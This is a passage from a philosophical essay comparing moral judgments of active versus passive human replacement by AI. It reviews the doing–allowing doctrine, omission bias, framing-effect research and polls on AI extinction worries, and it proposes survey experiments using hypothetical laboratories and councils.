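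Among the reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Of these, only the pain depends on how extinction happens. The loss of progress depends on what comes afterwards, so it might be a less compelling reason if AIs carried on human science.

*Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference abstract by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, describes an experiment that tried to isolate the wish for humanity to last. People preferred a future with one million people alive at a time for 300,000 years to one with a billion alive at a time for 300 years, although the total number of people and their happiness were the same. Someone with this preference has a reason to regret both active replacement and passive succession. They might even see some merit in a very slow decline, because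 it would keep humanity going for longer.

People also seem to value the lives that extinction would prevent. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) found that participants thought creating new happy people was good rather than neutral. They also describe an earlier study in which an economist asked people about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent thought the child's potential happiness and suffering were both relevant to the decision, while 15 per cent thought only the suffering was relevant.

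Much of the public would probably agree with the contractualist claim that freely chosen childlessness wrongs nobody, but still think something valuable has been lost.

None of these researchers set out to compare routes to extinction. Coleman and colleagues say they were interested in extinction in general, and they recommend that future work compare general questions with questions about a single cause. No published experiment appears to have compared an extinction that someone causes with one that someone allows, or to have measured the public's moral judgments of voluntary extinction or replacement by AI.

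A survey of philosophers may have come closer to measuring the doing–allowing distinction. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* includes Torres's invitation to the survey, which had about 50 questions. In the invitation, Torres asked whether causing or allowing humanity to disappear would be right or wrong, and whether it would matter if the extinction were entirely voluntary or if a new species of humans replaced us. The results do not appear to have been published.

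The comments under the invitation would be useful to anyone designing a new survey. One reader pointed out that calling a world without humanity "good" could mean that it is better than nothing or better than a world with people in it. Another complained that many questions required impossible predictions, such as how much well-being a world without humans would contain, and so answered "neither agree nor disagree" to much of the survey. A story about replacement by AI would need to specify whether the AIs are conscious and happy. Otherwise, participants who seem to disagree about morality might only be making different assumptions about the AIs.

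### Polls about AI and extinction

Pollsters have asked about AI and human extinction much more often than psychologists have. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 73 per cent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share among conservatives hardly changed.

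These polls measure forecasts and worries, not moral judgments. A person who expects AI to end humanity may think that killing people would be far worse than letting them dwindle, or that the two would be equally bad. The 46-point difference between The Argument's figure and Quinnipiac's also shows how much the results depend on whether pollsters ask people what is likely or what worries them.

A forecast does not measure how much people care about preventing the outcome. Only 6 per cent of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. In an experiment by Coleman and colleagues, participants who first considered a risk to a city of one million people set a lower bar for how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved to be society's highest priority, with a median of 9.5 per cent instead of 20. Yet when they had to divide limited resources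 between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education, they gave extinction no higher priority than other participants did.

Blue Rose Research asked about values more directly in a poll of just over 2,000 Americans. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 67 per cent took a negative view of a future run by AI, 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI. The questions were about the hopeful futures that AI companies describe, so many Americans dislike the idea of AIs in charge even when people are still alive. That dislike would apply to both routes to replacement, so it can't explain why people would find one worse.

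### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could build a direct test by adapting the story of the two infertility laboratories and varying three features. In every version, a laboratory wants AIs to inherit the Earth, a virus makes all adults infertile, and conscious, happy AIs replace humanity.

- **Act or omission:** the laboratory releases the virus, or it discovers that the virus has arisen naturally and leaves it alone, although it could easily stop it.
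- **Early deaths or none:** the virus also shortens every adult's life by 20 years, or it has no other effect.
- **Consent or none:** every adult has freely agreed to what the laboratory does, as has every child who later comes of age, or nobody outside the laboratory knows.

Together these make eight versions. Children are exempt from the virus because they can't consent. Shortening lives by 20 years, instead of killing everyone within a month, means the two endings take similar amounts of time, very roughly 80 and 100 years.

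Each participant would read one version and judge how wrong the laboratory's conduct was, how strong a reason it would need to justify that conduct, and how good or bad the world is after the last human has died. Participants should also rate how much the laboratory wanted humanity to end, because readers of the tennis story inferred a stronger intention from the harmful act.

The table shows what each position predicts. The row on omission bias is a prediction about most people, while each of the other rows describes how people would answer if they reasoned like that position's defenders.

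| Position | Releasing the virus compared with leaving it alone | Early deaths compared with full lives | No consent compared with consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission bias | More wrong, even if everyone consented | More wrong, because the harm is greater | More wrong, but consent does not close the gap between releasing and leaving alone |
| Doctrine of Doing and Allowing | Needs a stronger reason if nobody consented, but not if everyone did | Needs a stronger reason, especially for releasing the virus | Matters most when the laboratory releases the virus |
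| Killing, force and consent | Little difference | Much more wrong if nobody consented | Much more wrong |
| Only the resulting world matters | No difference | Slightly more wrong | No difference, apart from any distress |

The versions with consent would be especially informative because Quinn and Woollard base the doctrine on people's authority over their own bodies, and someone who agrees to the virus is exercising that authority. On their accounts, if everyone has agreed, the difference between releasing the virus and leaving it alone should largely disappear. If participants still thought releasing it was clearly worse, they would be responding to something other than a violation of rights, and omission bias would become a better explanation.

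In the versions without consent, the question about reasons would help distinguish two kinds of respondents. Someone who separates blame from justification, as Quinn does, would rate the two laboratories as similarly wrong but give different ratings for the reason each would need. People who generally condemn acts more than omissions would also rate the release as more wrong.

The table assumes that defenders of the third position object to people losing their lives or their choices. Defenders who object to force itself would answer more like people who accept the doctrine.

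All four positions allow the resulting world to be equally good in every version, since the same AIs flourish in the same empty cities. If participants still rated the world as worse when the laboratory had released the virus, their disapproval of how humanity ended would be affecting their judgment of the world that followed. Researchers would then have reason to distrust surveys that ask only how bad an extinction would be.

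In earlier studies, the average gap between judgments of acts and omissions was 0.45 standard deviations. The experiment would need about 210 participants to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size. It would need about 830 to have the same chance of detecting that consent removes the gap completely, because that means comparing one gap with another. If consent only halved the gap, the experiment would need about 3,300, more than the British and American samples of Schubert and colleagues combined.

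Another group of participants could read versions in which nothing replaces humanity. A total utilitarian should judge each of these endings much worse, because no happy AIs would make up for the missing people. A contractualist should find the laboratory's conduct just as wrong as before, since its victims would have the same complaints.

Researchers should also include the original massacre and the original slow decline, to see how much of the difference between them each feature explains. Suppose people rate the massacre 95 out of 100 for wrongness and the decline 25, but rate releasing a harmless-seeming infertility virus only 10 points above leaving one alone. The difference between acting and not acting would then account for about a seventh of the 70-point gap. This assumes that the features' effects add up, which Kagan's objection to Rachels gives some reason to doubt. The eight versions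 would show whether they do.

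## Can evidence show that the judgment is a bias?

Suppose researchers ran the experiment with the infertility laboratories, and most people judged releasing the virus to be much worse than leaving a natural one alone. Baron would call that omission bias, while Quinn would say that people had noticed a difference between two kinds of rights. Baron and Quinn could accept the same results and still disagree, because they have different standards for what counts as a mistake.

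### Two standards of error

By one standard, a moral judgment is mistaken if it departs from what would lead to the best outcome. The two laboratories bring about the same outcome, so by this standard it would be a mistake to think either one worse. But the standard assumes that doing and allowing are morally equivalent, which defenders of the doctrine deny. If 90 per cent of people distinguished between the laboratories, the experiment would show how many people agree with Foot and Quinn, but not that Foot and Quinn are wrong.

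The other standard is coherence. A judgment fails it if it depends on something that the person making it considers irrelevant. *Daniel Kahneman* (Voorhoeve, 2009), an interview with the psychologist, gives an example. Researchers asked people how much compensation to award a man whom a robber had shot in the arm. Some read that he was shot in his regular shop, others that he was in a different shop because his usual one was closed. The median award was $100,000 higher in the second case, because it is more poignant to be shot after an unlucky change of plan. Yet people do not think that poignancy is a good reason for a larger award, so they made a mistake by their own standards, whatever the right theory of compensation may be.

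Both sides of the dispute over AI can accept this standard. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that psychology cannot prove that a moral judgment is justified, but can show that people judge unreliably if they respond to factors that both sides agree are irrelevant.

By this standard, the judgment about the tennis story does not look like a bias. Kahneman expects anyone who sees both robbery stories to treat the choice of shop as irrelevant. But most of the students who read both endings of the tennis story still thought John's recommendation was worse than his silence.

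Other evidence is less favourable to the distinction. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* describes experiments on policies that either harmed a resource to prevent a greater harm to it or allowed the greater harm. When participants evaluated both options together, the total harm influenced their approval, but the difference between doing and allowing did not. A defender of the doctrine can reply that a resource, like Woollard's rare tree, has no authority over itself, so people were right to count only the damage. That is a good reply, but it doesn't help anyone who wants the doctrine to protect *Homo sapiens* as a species as well as the people in it.

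Coherence is also limited as a standard, because a conflict between two of someone's judgments shows that at least one is mistaken but not which. Suppose a woman condemns the massacre, is untroubled by the slow decline, and then realises that she cares a lot about humanity's future. She could become coherent by condemning the decline more, without condemning the massacre any less. Kahneman doubts that anyone can remove all such conflicts. He finds it deeply repugnant to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people, although he does not think any sensible rule explains why.

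### The debunking argument

A debunking argument undermines a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has made an argument of this kind about moral intuitions in general, which Colombo (2018), in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, applies to the doing–allowing distinction. For the two ways AI could replace humanity, it could be put like this:

1. People judge active replacement as worse than passive succession partly because they see the first as doing harm and the second as allowing it.
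2. Whether people see conduct as doing or allowing depends partly on how someone describes it.
3. A change of description that leaves the facts the same is morally irrelevant.
4. If people's judgments depend enough on something morally irrelevant, those judgments are unreliable.
5. Unreliable judgments do not support a moral principle unless something else backs them up.
6. So the judgment that active replacement is worse, in so far as it rests on this distinction, does not by itself support the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing.

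Defenders of the doctrine can hardly deny that mere differences in description are irrelevant, so the argument does not assume what they reject. It also leaves open whether the doctrine is true. People's reactions to the two routes could be poor evidence for a true doctrine, just as a jury that has read a misleading newspaper article could convict the right man even though its verdict is poor evidence of his guilt.

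### The disease problem

The best-known evidence about descriptions comes from a problem that Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised. Participants read that experts expect a disease to kill 600 people, then choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group reads about the people each programme will save, and the other reads about the people who will die.

| Wording | Certain option | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
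|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 72% | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 22% | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die | 78% |

The certain options are the same programme, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. The gambles are also the same as each other, and they too save 200 people on average. Yet support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed.

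Kahneman and Tversky explained this with prospect theory, which holds that people compare outcomes with a reference point and mind a loss more than a missed gain. The word "saved" suggests a starting point at which all 600 are dead, so people take the sure gain. The word "die" suggests that all 600 are alive, so people gamble to avoid a sure loss.

Tamara Horowitz argues in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998) that prospect theory can also explain a judgment that philosophers use to support the doctrine. A murder victim starts out alive, so the death looks like a loss. Someone drowning seems as good as dead, so if nobody helps, the death looks like a missed gain. People could therefore see killing as worse than letting die even if they have no moral view about the difference. By the same reasoning, the massacre would seem worse than the decline because eight billion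 people lose what they have, whereas the decline only fails to add people who do not exist yet.

This explanation casts less doubt on the judgment about AI than on judgments about the disease. In the disease problem, the difference between a loss and a missed gain is only in the wording. But there is a real difference between a woman whom an AI system kills and a child who is never conceived, and a contractualist would say that this difference is exactly what matters. Horowitz's explanation may be correct about how people think without giving them any reason to change their minds about AI.

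*Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999) objects that Horowitz misunderstands the role of reflection in moral thinking. People can ask whether there is a good reason for their first reaction, compare it with their other views, and then keep it or give it up.

Kahneman is sceptical when philosophers explain their own intuitions, and compares them to people under post-hypnotic suggestion. A hypnotist tells a man that he will open the window when he hears a clap. The man does so, and when asked why, he says the room felt warm. Kahneman is right that the man does not know why he opened the window, but if the room really was warm, opening it was sensible. Similarly, a philosopher who is wrong about the cause of an intuition may still have found a good reason for it, and the only way to tell is to examine the reason.

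Colombo reverses Horowitz's explanation, suggesting that the doing–allowing distinction may explain the effect of the wording. People who read that 400 will die may see themselves as killing 400 people, while people who read that 200 will be saved may see themselves as rescuing 200 and allowing the rest to die. If they think doing harm is worse than allowing it, they will gamble to avoid doing it, which fits the percentages equally well. But this explanation raises another problem for defenders of the distinction, because it implies that a change of wording can make people see allowing harm as doing harm.

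### When everyone has something to lose

Frances Kamm replied to Horowitz with a case in which every possible victim faces a loss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a plague of poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours and kill everyone who has not had anti-venom. You are driving five healthy people to hospital to get some. One healthy person is blocking the road, and you will arrive in time only if you drive over them. Doing so still seems wrong, although all six are healthy now and have their lives to lose.

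Someone could defend Horowitz's explanation by saying that people think of the five as already doomed, because the snakes are on their way. That is possible, but it makes the explanation hard to test, since almost anyone who needs rescue could count as doomed.

The two infertility laboratories meet Kamm's test better than the massacre and the slow decline do. Everyone starts out fertile and loses the same thing, whether a laboratory releases the virus or lets a natural one spread. If people still thought the release was worse, their dislike of losses could not be the reason. That dislike could explain part of the much larger gap between the massacre and the decline, because many of the decline's "victims" never exist.

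Kamm also claims that wording cannot change whether conduct is doing or allowing. Except where several causes would each have been enough to cause the outcome, the correct starting point is what would happen if the agent did not intervene. In the disease problem, the disease would kill all 600 people, so every programme merely allows some deaths, and anyone who thinks otherwise has misread the problem.

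Colombo accepts Kamm's argument that the distinction is not just a dislike of losses, but rejects this second claim because Kamm must already know what the distinction is to say which description is right. If philosophers derive the distinction from people's intuitions, they cannot then use it to reject the intuitions that do not fit. Kamm could answer that intuitions about clear cases are enough to establish a test that can then settle unclear ones, just as people learn to use a ruler on straight edges before they trust it over their eyes in an optical illusion. This answer is reasonable if the unclear case is of the same kind as the clear ones, but the end of humanity may be a different kind of case.

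### How large framing effects are

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments on wording of this type, with 49,564 participants. In studies where each person saw only one wording, the average effect was *d* = 0.50 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). But there were suspiciously few small studies with weak results, and many studies only just reached statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues used a statistical method to fill in 93 results that seemed to be missing, the average fell to 0.22 (interval 0.16 to 0.28).

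If the effect of wording is 0.50, a randomly chosen reader of one wording will lean further in the expected direction than a randomly chosen reader of the other about 64 per cent of the time. If the effect is 0.22, this happens 56 per cent of the time. The average gap between judgments of acts and omissions is 0.45, about as large as the uncorrected effect of wording.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of stories, despite the number of participants. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of story, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from variations on it, and only 36 from anything else. The evidence therefore shows a good deal about whether people prefer gambles when they read about deaths, but much less about whether wording changes how they judge killing and letting die.

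An experiment about a runaway trolley bears more directly on that question. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, described the same options to some people as killing and to others as saving. People were more willing to agree that a bystander should divert the trolley when they read that this would save five people than when they read that it would kill one. According to Colombo (2024), in *Doing, Allowing, Framing*, people approved of diverting it under either wording, but more confidently when the wording was about saving. Petrinovich and O'Neill also reported that framing effects were not always large and did not always appear.

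So wording may affect how strongly people hold a moral view without reversing it. Hardly anyone would prefer the massacre to the slow decline because of a change of verb. The comparison of the two laboratories is much more sensitive to wording, because the difference between them is smaller. A pollster might get different answers by writing that the second laboratory "let the virus take its course" than by writing that it "condemned humanity to infertility".

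It is harder to say how many people a change in wording affects. Suppose 60 per cent approve of a policy under one description and 40 per cent under another. The description made a difference to at least 20 per cent, but the true figure could be higher. If 30 per cent switched from approval to disapproval and 10 per cent switched the other way, it made a difference to 40 per cent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue for this sort of reason, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, that experimenters need to show the same person both descriptions, and they did so for four kinds of framing.

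The philosopher Joshua May thinks that framing affects too few moral judgments, and too weakly, to discredit moral beliefs. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, reply that May's estimates are too low and that even effects of that size would be a problem for moral beliefs. According to the 2021 analysis, how much unreliability is too much depends on the stakes. By that standard, whether AI should replace humanity is too important a question to settle by intuition.

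But this applies to every side of the dispute. Baron's claim that equal aims and equal results make two choices equally bad also rests on a moral judgment, as does the total utilitarian's belief that more happy AIs make a world better. Nobody has shown that wording doesn't affect these judgments. McDonald and colleagues conclude only that people need arguments for their moral judgments, not that such judgments are never justified. Woollard tries to supply one with an argument about what it means for a body to belong to someone.

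### Is the end of humanity an unusual case?

Colombo defends the doing–allowing distinction as a heuristic, a quick rule that usually gives the right answer. It works because people who do harm are more likely than people who allow it to intend the harm, break a rule or cause something serious, according to Colombo.

In this account, people class conduct as doing harm when it departs from what they regard as normal and that departure is enough to explain the harm. Colombo illustrates this with a story in which Alice poisons a man's drink and his bodyguard, who has the antidote, keeps it in her pocket. Let *A* be 1 if Alice poisons the drink, *B* be 1 if the bodyguard gives the antidote, and *D* be 1 if the man dies. Then

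*D* = *A* × (1 − *B*).

In the story *A* = 1 and *B* = 0, so *D* = 1. We classify someone's conduct by replacing it with what people would normally expect and checking whether the man survives. People don't normally poison drinks, so for Alice we set *A* to 0. The man then lives, and Alice has done harm. Colombo assumes that people don't normally hand out antidotes either, so for the bodyguard *B* stays at 0. The man still dies, and the bodyguard has only allowed the harm.

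Now suppose everyone expects bodyguards to carry antidotes and use them. The normal value of *B* becomes 1, and the man would have lived if *B* had been 1, so by the same reasoning the bodyguard has done harm by doing nothing, even though only people's expectations have changed. Likewise, in passive succession, a government that does nothing about falling births would be allowing the decline if people regarded small families as normal, but doing harm if they expected governments to sustain the population.

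Colombo thinks the heuristic is less reliable when a case is unfamiliar, when its description leaves a lot out, or when important norms conflict. The massacre is unprecedented in scale, but killing people who want to live is familiar, and no respectable norm supports it. The slow decline has all three features. Nobody has watched a species dwindle by choice over 960 years, and a short description of the decline leaves open whether AI helped to cause it. The case also sets people's freedom to decide how many children to have against whatever they owe to humanity's future.

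If the heuristic misleads people about AI, it probably makes them judge the decline too leniently rather than the massacre too harshly, and Baron would agree. His co-authors compare people who misapply the heuristic to a pupil who uses the formula for a parallelogram on a trapezoid. This is close to Colombo's view, and the main difference is that Colombo is more impressed by how often the heuristic works.

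Quinn and Woollard might therefore find Colombo's defence unwelcome. If the distinction matters only as a sign of bad intentions, broken rules and serious consequences, it should carry no weight when people know these are the same, as in the two laboratories. Colombo's account supports condemning the massacre more strongly than the decline, because the two differ in intention, consent and early deaths, but it gives much less support to the doctrine.

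### When disapproval decides what counts as doing

Under the doctrine, people are supposed to decide whether a company is doing harm or allowing it before they decide how strong a justification it needs. However, *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) reports two experiments in which people were more likely to see behaviour as doing if it was morally bad.

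Arguments about the slow decline therefore risk being circular. A reader who despises a company that sells AI companions may say that it is ending humanity, while one who admires it may say that it merely allows people to choose. Both can appeal to the doctrine, but their conclusions only repeat the opinions they started with. If psychologists counted such answers as evidence that people judge doing harm more harshly than allowing it, they would be counting the same disapproval twice.

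However, moral opinion does not fully determine whether people classify an act as doing harm or allowing it. Nearly everyone who thinks it permissible to kill in self-defence still calls it killing. People are less consistent about parents who starve a baby. Colombo describes this as an obvious case of allowing harm, but says many people class it as harming the baby.

Cushman and colleagues do not think their finding is a special problem for the distinction, because moral opinions also affect whether people think someone caused or intended a result. This is not very reassuring, because Cushman and Young (2011) argue that the difference between actions and omissions affects moral judgment mainly through beliefs about causation. Those beliefs would give the distinction an independent basis if they were free of moral influence, but the other experiments suggest that moral opinions partly influence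 them.

An experiment by Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues, reported in *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, points the other way. People's classification of an act as a killing depended on whether its good or bad effects came first, while their judgment of whether it was wrong depended on what the agent intended. The researchers conclude that people do not seem to base the moral judgment on the classification. If so, there is no circle, but the debunking argument is weakened, because it assumes that people condemn active replacement partly because they class it as doing harm. The doctrine would also be somewhat weaker as a description of how people think.

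Researchers could check for circularity by changing what dies out. One group would read about an AI system that buys up land until a human population disappears, and another would read about the same steps leading to the disappearance of an invasive weed. Each group would say whether the system's owners made this happen or let it happen. If people say that the owners got rid of the humans but let the weed die out, their moral opinions must be affecting the label. If they use the same label for both, the classification can serve as an independent reason for judging the owners.

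### Switching the default

In the original comparison, humanity is safe from removal unless somebody acts. Reversing this default can help distinguish a bias from a principle. Such tests are modeled on the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed for detecting status quo bias.

Suppose that a group of engineers, all now dead, built a machine that adds a drug to the world's water. The drug makes most people infertile without their consent and has no other effect, so each generation is smaller than the last. Conscious, happy AIs take humanity's place. A council that had no part in building the machine could stop it at once by pressing a button, with no downside, but it wants the AIs to inherit the Earth. The phase-out will continue unless people act.

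If researchers compared this only with a council that starts such a machine, they would change two things at once, whether the council acts and whether it leaves things as they are. Four versions of the case separate these differences. In all four, the council has the same aim and humanity ends in the same way.

| The machine | The council's conduct | Omission bias | Principled distinction | Concern for victims |
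|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is off, and starts only on the council's order | Orders it to start | Worse | Harder to justify | Equally wrong |
| Is off, but starts next year unless the council cancels it | Does nothing | Less bad | Easier to justify | Equally wrong |
| Is running, but stops unless the council renews it | Renews it | Worse | Harder to justify | Equally wrong |
| Is running, and continues unless the council stops it | Does nothing | Less bad | Easier to justify | Equally wrong |

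Suppose people rate the wrongness of the council's conduct out of 100, and the average ratings for the four rows, from top to bottom, are 90, 70, 84 and 56. The two councils that act average 87 and the two that do nothing average 63, so acting adds 24 points. The two versions with the machine off average 80 and the two with it running average 70, so beginning something new adds 10. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows would find a gap of 34 points and might attribute all of it to omission bias, when 10 of those points came from a preference for leaving things as they are.

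The 24 points could still reflect either a bias or a principle. To tell which, researchers could change who controls the machine. If the council's own staff run it on the council's behalf, Quinn would say that the council does harm even if nobody touches a button, like the passenger who lets her train run over someone because she wants it to keep going. People who follow such a principle should judge doing nothing almost as harshly as acting when the machine is the council's own, and less harshly when it is somebody else's. People who simply dislike action should judge doing nothing less harshly than acting in both cases.

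Someone concerned only with the victims would not care who runs the machine, because in every version the same people lose the ability to have children and the council could spare them without any sacrifice.

A second check is to ask respondents what the council ought to do, rather than how badly it has behaved. Suppose a respondent says that it would be wrong to start the machine, but that once it is running the council may as well leave it on. The doctrine does not support this answer, because even allowing harm needs some justification, and stopping the machine has no downside. Unless the respondent can point to a downside that the story leaves out, such as the risk of breaking the water supply, they seem to have simply accepted the default. If they also agree that it should make no difference whether the machine is already on, their answer is a mistake by their own standards.

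Population decline from low birth rates resembles the running machine, since it will also continue unless people act. But when the council presses the button, it gives people back a choice that somebody took from them. Reversing a decline that people have freely chosen would require many of them to have children they do not want. Someone can therefore coherently stop the machine at once and leave such a decline alone. It would be harder to defend stopping the machine while ignoring couples who want children but cannot afford a home, if a government could help them at little cost.
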